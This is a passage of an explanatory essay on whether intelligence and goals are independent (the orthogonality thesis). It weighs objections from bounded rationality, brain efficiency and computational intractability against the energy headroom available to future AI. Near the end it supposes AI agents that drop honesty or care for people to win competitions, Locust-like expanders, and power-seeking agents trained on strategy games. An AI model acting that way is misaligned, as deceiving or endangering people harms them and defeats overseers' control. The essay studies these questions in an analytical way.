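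In theory, an ideal agent assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it learns something, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. You can give such an agent any utility function you like without affecting its beliefs, which makes orthogonality look obvious. But no real agent can do the calculation. Just 300 yes-or-no facts can combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The objection goes on from there:

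1. Real agents can only approximate the ideal.
2. Less capable agents approximate it badly, and their preferences often conflict, so no utility function describes what they want.
3. Conflicting preferences waste resources, so more capable agents tend to make theirs consistent.
4. An agent's values therefore tend to change as it becomes more capable, and intelligence and goals don't vary independently.

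The usual illustration of the third step is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. A trader can take them from tea to cocoa to coffee and back to tea, so they end up with the drink they started with and three pence less.

So capable minds lose resources by acting on inconsistent goals, while simple minds can't do the calculations that perfectly consistent goals require. Proponents of this objection conclude that the strong form of the thesis is false, and that the weak form is doubtful for inconsistent goals.

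Neither problem applies to a capable agent that wants paperclips, because that goal is consistent. When a reader raised circular preferences in Arbital's comments, a reply pointed out that the arguments that rely on orthogonality still work if the thesis covers only consistent goals, since a paperclip maximiser and a friendly AI would both still be possible. The reader answered that intelligence might exclude other goals too, for reasons nobody has found yet, just as no whole number has two different prime factorisations even though there are infinitely many whole numbers.

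### Where beliefs end and values begin

A defender might say that only an agent's beliefs improve with intelligence, while its values stay fixed. Critics reply that an agent's behaviour doesn't show which is which. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the largest total of

*probability of each state of the world × utility of the action's outcome in that state*

An agent's choices stay the same if the probability of some states doubles relative to the others and the utilities in those states are halved. For example, someone who thinks rain is 20% likely will make the same choices about umbrellas as someone who thinks it is 33% likely but cares half as much about what happens on rainy days. Nobody expects beliefs to be independent of intelligence, so if a change in beliefs can offset a change in values, critics doubt that values are independent of it either. They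 regard this argument as weaker than the one about consistency, because it shows only that an observer can't separate beliefs from values using behaviour alone. The machinery inside the agent might still keep them separate.

Critics also point to *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. It simulates a market in which programs bet on the statements. The market keeps adjusting the probabilities to fit its other results, even for statements that can never be settled from the axioms in use, whose probabilities look like free choices, much as values do. These probabilities don't have to converge on one answer. Critics expect a capable mind's values to behave in the same way. But logical induction takes far too much computation to run on realistic problems, so it is only indirect evidence about minds that engineers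 might build.

Moral arguments change what people say they value and how they act, and nobody has found separate parts of the brain for beliefs and values. This makes it hard to say what a person's fixed final goals are, though an artificial mind could be designed to separate beliefs and values more clearly.

### Goals in outdated concepts

An agent also needs concepts to express its goal. It replaces some of these concepts as it learns more, and its goal may then no longer refer to anything. Arbital's comments mention an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning materials released. Once the agent learns about oxygen, it has nothing to maximise.

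Some concepts survive a change of theory. Physicists can translate "temperature" into the average energy of moving molecules, so an agent that wanted a warm room could go on wanting it. The concept of a paperclip falls between those that survive and those that don't, because an agent that understood electrostatics might wonder whether a charge that holds two sheets together counts as a paperclip.

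One objection is that goals depend on concepts, more intelligent agents revise their concepts, and nobody knows a satisfactory general way to translate a goal into new ones. Intelligence would therefore affect which goals an agent can easily have. If a goal's concepts fit badly with an accurate picture of the world, the agent has to either let the goal change or do the extra work of maintaining a translation and consulting it when it makes plans. Critics suggest that wanting paperclips comes most naturally to minds of roughly human intelligence.

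### Goals that reuse the mind's machinery

Another argument concerns the length of the shortest complete description of an agent, such as a computer program. If intelligence and goals were independent, you would expect

*length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant*

But a goal can sometimes reuse parts of the mind that pursues it. A mind that works by looking for analogies between abstract structures already contains most of what it needs to want elegant analogies, whereas a goal about paperclips would need extra code to define a paperclip. Some pairings of mind and goal therefore have shorter descriptions than others, which contradicts the strong form of the thesis as these critics read it.

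A common way of weighing possibilities halves the probability for each extra bit of description. By that rule, a goal with a description 20 bits shorter than another's is about a million times more likely. But 20 bits is a trivial amount of memory, and a longer description doesn't necessarily make a program slower. So this argument is more about which minds are likely to arise than about how much computation they need.

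### Replies to the bounded-rationality critics

One reply is that their conclusion makes little practical difference, because if capable minds don't all end up with the same values, people still have to make sure an AI's values are good. Early alignment researchers had also allowed for values that develop with reflection.

Another reply is that the objection is of little use unless someone can say how closely intelligence and values are linked. One critic guessed that, drawn as two lines, they would be only about three degrees apart, but admitted it was unclear what this angle would measure. A defender compared the link to the slight curvature of space in general relativity, which gunners can safely ignore when they aim. For many discussions of alignment, it may be just as safe to treat values and beliefs as independent.

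Other readers objected that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. The critics accept this for the weak form, but complain that people often use the thesis to predict what actual AIs will want, which the weak form can't support.

### Cannell's argument that efficient minds must be brain-like

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues from hardware to the kind of AI that people will build:

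1. The brain is close to the practical limits for conventional computing.
2. Any other conventional machine near those limits faces the same trade-offs between energy, memory and speed, so it will arrive at similar solutions.
3. Competition rewards efficiency.
4. Advanced AI will therefore be brain-like and will need something like a human education.

Yudkowsky and DaemonicSigil dispute the first premise. Cannell supports the second with an argument about how the brain uses memory. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits of sensory information in a lifetime, after compression, and that the brain's synapses store about the same amount. He doubts that this is a coincidence, because a learning machine needs room to store what it has observed. He argues that, on a fixed energy budget, a huge, slow memory is more powerful than a small, fast one.

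He also thinks the brain reaches conclusions in close to the fewest possible steps. People can recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step of neural processing takes about ten milliseconds, so recognition takes between ten and a hundred sequential steps. If that is near the minimum, no AI could think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same conventional hardware. As further evidence, he notes that artificial networks trained on natural images develop features like those in the visual cortex.

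Cannell expects that if advanced AIs resemble simulated humans, neuroscience and psychology will be more useful for AI safety than abstract philosophy and mathematics. He therefore urges anyone who wants to create benevolent AI to study the brain.

He argues that a mind with an architecture very different from a brain's would need more energy to do the same thinking. That would be true whatever the mind's goals were, so to reach a conclusion about goals he would need the further premise that brain-like minds with humanlike training end up with humanlike goals.

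Some of Cannell's own evidence suggests that architecture leaves much about a mind undetermined. He describes the cortex as a general learning system whose visual areas would learn to process sound or sonar if they received those signals instead. His analysis also excludes the brain's learned "software", which he equates with the mind. People have devoted their lives to goals as different as charity and conquest, even though human brains share one architecture.

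The range of human goals may still be narrow. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different although their brains would have looked almost identical. He considers their minds very similar when compared with all possible minds. If engineers had to copy the brain's design and give each AI a humanlike upbringing, the goals of real AIs might cluster near human ones. This would depend mainly on the upbringing, because a developer could train a brain-like network with rewards that no child has ever received.

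### A claimed proof that learning a human mind is intractable

A more mathematical argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a humanlike mind from data. The engineer can collect perfect samples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is very low. With some non-negligible probability, the engineer must end up with a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

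*probability that A's behaviour is humanlike ≥ chance + ε(n)*

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The question is whether any method can do this in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

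The proof compares the engineer's task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone supplies examples labelled 0 or 1 and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is *NP-hard* to find out which. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems. The proof then has three steps:

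1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a polynomial-time learning method. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each input as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
2. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, it almost certainly doesn't.
3. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which is supposed to be impossible, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

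Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one general ability such as language. They call existing systems "decoys", which look humanlike only until someone tests them rigorously. They also argue that engineers couldn't get around the problem by building abilities separately and combining them, because that would amount to a tractable way of building the whole mind.

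*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) disputes the first step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured, as when chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. A method could learn such patterns well and still fail on the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random.

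Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things people have already done. If you replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, the mathematics is unchanged, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. It establishes only that no efficient method can learn *every* pattern that a short program could produce, which researchers already knew. Real learning methods have *inductive biases*, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others, and a bias that suits human behaviour could make learning it feasible.

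Guerzhoy considers two ways to repair the proof. One is to define humanlike behaviour mathematically and show that this specific behaviour is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition. The other is to find a part of human behaviour that no method can learn, perhaps how people carry out complicated algorithms by hand. But people usually write down the intermediate steps of such calculations, and the algorithms might be easy to learn from data that included those steps. Leaving them out could make the problem artificial, like asking a program to predict messages encrypted with a secret key.

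Guerzhoy's objection looks correct, though he doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. Language models predict what people write far better than chance, which counts against the claim that existing systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. This can't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

Even a sound version of van Rooij and colleagues' proof would show only that humanlike minds are hard to build by learning from data, not what those minds would want. They assume that a suitable program exists, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding it. The proof also covers only programs that behave like people, so it does not imply any added difficulty in building an AI that makes paperclips and does not behave like a person.

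## Does ample headroom answer those objections?

Ample headroom answers the objection that some goals take a lot of extra computation, provided the extra computation doesn't grow too quickly as the agent's problems get larger. It can't make a goal feasible if the extra computation grows exponentially. It also doesn't help if a mind's values depend on its beliefs, because no amount of energy would make them independent.

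### Overheads that a mind could afford

Overhead is least burdensome when it is a fixed amount of computation. Suppose an agent spends 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on keeping its goal from drifting, however powerful it becomes. That is a tenth of the agent's computation if it runs at one brain-equivalent, but only a ten-millionth if it runs at a million.

A goal might instead multiply all of the agent's computation by a constant factor. One brain-equivalent takes about 1 kilowatt on 2026 hardware. A factor of 100 raises this to 100 kilowatts, and a factor of 10,000 raises it to 10 megawatts, a little less than the average power of a three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations. The chips would be a bigger obstacle than the electricity. Ten thousand brain-equivalents take about 33,000 H100 processors, which would have cost a billion dollars at their 2023 price. If chips become 200 times as efficient, the 10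 megawatts falls to 50 kilowatts. At the Landauer limit, which allows about 35 million times as many operations per joule as 2026 hardware sustains, it falls to about 0.3 watts.

Large groups of minds have less headroom. A million brain-equivalents with an overhead of 10,000 would use half as much energy as the world does now. Chips 200 times as efficient would cut that to 50 gigawatts, slightly less than today's data centres use.

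Some goals take more computation as the number of people or things they concern grows. For example, an agent might care how each person's life affects every other person's, and spend one operation on each pair whenever it scores a plan. Eight billion people make 6.4 × 10¹⁹ such pairs. Scoring 1,000 plans a second would take 64 gigawatts on 2026 hardware, but only 320 megawatts on chips 200 times as efficient. With 10 megawatts and 2026 hardware, the agent could score plans at the same rate for a population of 100 million.

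If the agent instead cares about every group of three people, covering the whole world would take 25 million times present world energy use. Even a millionfold gain in efficiency would only reduce that to 25 times present use. With that gain and a one-gigawatt power station, the agent could again cover about 100 million people.

If the computation a problem needs grows as *nᵈ*, where *n* is the problem's size, then a headroom of *H* makes the largest feasible problem *H*^(1/*d*) times as large. The table compares this with exponential growth. Forethought estimates that chips can improve on their peak ratings by about six orders of magnitude, and its total for the solar system is 32 orders of magnitude.

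| How computation grows | Gain from 6 orders of magnitude | Gain from 32 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | a million times larger | 10³² times larger |
| *n*² | 1,000 times larger | 10¹⁶ times larger |
| *n*³ | 100 times larger | 5 × 10¹⁰ times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 20 more binary choices | 106 more binary choices |

These sums assume that the agent applies its goal exactly, which it may not need to do. A random sample of 10,000 people gives a good estimate of average welfare whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sampling works less well for a goal such as making sure nobody is tortured, because a sample can easily miss a few victims.

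*Bounded Morality* (2026) treats several ethical theories as different ways to use limited computation. Each involves choosing how detailed a picture of the situation to use and how many steps ahead to look. An agent with little computation may miss the best action, but it can still pursue a rough version of a demanding goal.

### Overheads that energy can't cover

If an agent has to check every combination of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the work. One brain-equivalent running for a year could check about 3 × 10²² combinations at one operation each, which is enough for 74 choices. A million times as much computation would be enough for 94.

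The table's figure of 106 extra choices is too high, because Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude include 12 for better AI software, and software that learns from less data doesn't speed up a blind search. The 20 orders that come from chips and energy add only 66 choices, for a total of about 140, so a blind search still couldn't solve a problem with 300.

A cleverer method can help more than a bigger power supply. If it needs only 2^(*n*/2) steps, the same year of computing covers 149 choices, more than blind search could cover with all the energy of the Sun. So when critics say that a goal needs exponential computation, this may be true of the obvious method but not of every possible one.

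Other alleged links between goals and intelligence don't come from limits on computation. If a mind uses the same machinery for believing and valuing, learning something new may change what it wants. Faster chips would let it learn faster, so its values could change more often.

### How the objections fare

Ample headroom mostly answers the objection that some goals take too much computation to apply. Even with an overhead factor of 1,000, a single mind needs only a megawatt of power. An agent still couldn't apply a goal that required exponential computation, but Yudkowsky's tractability condition already excludes such goals when the difficulty lies in finding outward actions.

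Headroom is also enough for most of the upkeep that Christiano described, such as suppressing parts of the mind that start to serve their own ends. But Arbital attributes to him the further worry that perhaps only some goals can stay stable in a powerful mind with limited resources. One possible reason is that a mind retraining parts of itself can more easily check whether they produce the right sense data than whether they achieve the right results in the outside world. Extra energy won't create a reliable check for a goal if none exists.

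Millidge's argument about flexibility still applies to a machine that must be ready for any goal, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't require such a machine. If the machine stored answers for every goal that can be described in 30 bits, it would need a billion sets of answers. Six orders of magnitude of headroom would extend the descriptions to only 50 bits.

An agent can also be fairly flexible without being able to handle every goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent that receives its goal as an input. Two numbers describe the agent's ability: how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, and how complex a goal can be before that guarantee no longer holds. More computation could improve either number without making the agent good at every goal.

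The bounded-rationality critics make several claims, and headroom affects them differently. They are right that no real agent can reason perfectly over hundreds of facts, and more energy won't change that. But an agent doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to want paperclips. When it learns new physics, it can keep a translation between its old concepts and its new ones, and if consulting the translation doubles the work of planning, headroom easily covers the extra computation. However, some goals, such as maximising phlogiston, may have no good translation.

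The remaining claims are not about energy. An observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching its choices, however fast the agent thinks. The argument that some goals reuse a mind's existing machinery is about how long a description each goal needs, and storing an extra 20 bits takes a computer almost no energy.

Cannell's argument depends on headroom more than any of the others, because its first premise is that the brain has very little. At 4-bit precision, the efficiency ceiling for conventional chips is about 100 times the central estimate for the brain. If chips reached that ceiling, an AI that needed 100 times as many operations as a brain could match its energy use. Competition hasn't yet forced designers to copy the brain's efficiency, since companies run AI on chips that use about 50 times as much energy per operation as the brain does. If the brain's true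 efficiency is at the top of its estimated range, Cannell's premise looks much more plausible, but he would still need to show that a brain-like design leads to humanlike goals.

Headroom does not answer van Rooij and colleagues' objection. If every method of learning a humanlike mind took exponential time, a millionfold gain would let Dr. Ingenia handle situations only about 20 bits longer. Guerzhoy replies that human behaviour is far more structured than the proof allows for, but that argument is unrelated to energy.

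### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Several arguments about intractability assume that certain problems are hard, and AI systems overturned one of those assumptions in October 2026. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

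An OpenAI model found a method that beats this bound. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that its running time is roughly 2 to a power proportional to *n* log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another method that beats the bound, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both methods also count the solutions.

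The new methods make no practical difference to an agent. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the result also leaves open whether P equals NP, which is the question of whether polynomial-time methods exist for all problems whose solutions are easy to check.

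Anyone who used the hypothesis to argue that a goal must take exponential time has therefore lost a premise, though the conclusion might still be true. Fortnow stresses that this doesn't make the results derived from the hypothesis false. The new method also doesn't improve on the best known ones for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

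The refutation doesn't affect van Rooij and colleagues' proof, because they assume only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, and the new running time is far from polynomial. The goal about the universe's SHA-512 hash is also still just as hopeless.

The refutation slightly affects the argument from bounded rationality. If each of 300 facts is as likely to be true as false, the probability that a set of rules holds is the share of true/false combinations that satisfy the rules. Counting those combinations no longer has to take fully exponential time when each rule involves only a few facts. But for 300 facts, the new method would still go through every combination, so a real agent would still have to approximate.

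### Are physical limits neutral between goals?

Defenders of orthogonality have an argument that doesn't depend on headroom. The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, is the same whether the bit is part of a plan to cure malaria or to make paperclips. If two goals need the same number of erasures, a mind operating at that limit could have either one.

This argument holds for the physical limit itself, though a particular piece of hardware could favour one goal over another. Real hardware wastes less energy on the calculations it was designed for, which is the mismatch cost that Wolpert and Kolchinsky analysed. A chip made for one goal could therefore be less efficient at serving another, but an engineer could design a different chip for the second goal.

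The best reply is that critics deny that all goals need the same number of erasures. They think some goals need more operations, and a mind with no headroom would have to give something up to pursue those goals. If a goal needed twice as many operations, the mind could consider only half as many plans. If Dettmers is right that capability rises by one step with each tenfold increase in resources, the mind would lose about a third of a step. It would lose two steps if the goal needed 100 times as many operations.

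Given the neutrality argument, critics need to show that some goals take much more computation than others. Arbital gives a reason to expect the differences to be small in many cases. A paperclip maximiser needn't value science for its own sake to see that research would help it make more paperclips. If it can predict the benefits of research as well as a curious agent can, its simpler goal puts it at no disadvantage.

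Most of a capable mind's work could be the same whatever its goal. Suppose it uses 99% of its computation for tasks that serve almost any goal, such as understanding physics and predicting people, and 1% for applying its own goal. If that last part took 100 times as much computation, the total would only about double. Nobody has measured these shares in a real mind, and they could be very different for a goal that requires constant attention to how other people are doing.

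### Competition with more efficient rivals

A critic can accept all this and still object that what physics allows in principle doesn't help an AI that has to compete today. Two rivals can buy the same chips, so better chips lower costs for both. If one has a goal with a tenfold overhead, it still needs ten times as much computing power as its rival, and customers would presumably choose the rival.

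Small handicaps can also compound. Two AI-run businesses might start at the same size and reinvest everything they earn. If one doubles every year and the other, with a 5% overhead, doubles every 1.05 years, the first will be nearly twice as large after 20 years. If the second took two years to double, the first would be about 1,000 times as large. Christiano's estimate that a 5% handicap barely affects the odds was for a single race, not a long series of them.

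The best reply is that an agent can put off serving its goal until it has finished competing. Carl Shulman described an extreme case on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), in which two civilisations spread through the universe with self-copying probes. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the furthest galaxies they can.

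Until then, the Eudaimonians' goal is just an extra instruction in each probe's memory. Shulman suggests that this might increase the stored data by a billionth and, since data is a small part of a probe, slow travel by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

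Even a trillionth would be decisive if the race never ended, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can go, because it carries distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman also expects error-correcting codes to stop the instruction from mutating. In the comments, Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about such races, agreed with the strategy but said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

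This reply relies on what Christiano called the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is roughly that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and so have no built-in disadvantage. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, thinks this assumption may well be false in important ways. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying. One that has to protect fragile humans has a weak point its rivals lack, and one that wants its successors to share its values has to use resources to ensure that they do.

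Locusts are hard to compete with because they don't want resources for anything later. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, which would be self-defeating for anyone who wanted to use the galaxy. Two civilisations that want to use galaxies could agree not to waste them, but Locusts have no reason to agree to this. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with these values. He also finds this alarming, because whoever enforced the limits would need a great deal of power.

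Shulman's reply therefore works best for goals about how things eventually turn out. A paperclip maximiser can wait until the competition is over to pursue its goal, and so can a utilitarian who cares only about the final total of happiness. But an agent that gave up honesty or care for people alive now during the competition would already have violated those values. Competition therefore threatens some humane goals more than the goal of making paperclips, which fits Christiano's suspicion that failures of orthogonality would mostly be bad news.

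### What this means for each form of the thesis

Headroom removes most of the energy objection to the weak form of the thesis. This form requires only that some possible agent pursues each tractable goal, and physics allows such an agent even if its goal multiplies its energy use by a constant factor in the millions. A critic can still argue that certain goals don't fit any accurate picture of the world, or that no mind could keep them stable, but can't use energy limits to support either claim.

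Headroom doesn't prove the weak form either. Arbital cites mathematical formulas for agents that could pursue any goal with unlimited computing power. But as of early 2017, the latest designs for agents that can modify themselves and keep their goals took time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reason about. If the time for statements of size *n* is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, then 32 orders of magnitude more computing power raises the largest manageable *n* only from about 6 to 7.5.

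But the resources required are the same for every goal. Arbital argues that nobody knows of a reason why an efficient design should exist for an agent that maximises worthwhile happiness but not for one that maximises paperclips. It is reasonable to expect critics to give such a reason, though the argument doesn't provide an efficient design. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* argues further that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal. Whether they can depends mostly on engineering methods, so spare energy doesn't settle the question.

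Headroom does much less to answer objections to the strong form, which compares agents with equal resources. Yudkowsky's 95% test allows an overhead of about 5%. Spare energy can bring an overhead below that threshold only if the overhead is a fixed amount. The agent that uses 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to guard its goal would pass once it had about two brain-equivalents in total. It would also meet Christiano's stricter standard, because the overhead would be a shrinking share of its computation as it grew. An agent whose overhead was a constant factor of two would fail both tests at any size.

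The goals that real AI systems end up with depend much more on how developers train them than on physical limits. Millidge notes in *orthogonality is expensive* that a system which saves computation by relying on learned answers may do badly with a different reward, and may have learned only the facts about the world that mattered for the old one. The need to save computation therefore favours systems whose goals match their training, even when physics would allow many other goals.

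That could be good or bad, depending on the training. One commenter on Millidge's post suggested that models trained on large amounts of human text are good at pursuing most goals a person might plausibly have. Another expected friendly conversation to come easily to a chatbot, and power-seeking to come more easily to an agent trained to win long strategy games. On that view, alignment would get harder as companies trained more systems to plan far ahead, regardless of how much energy was available.
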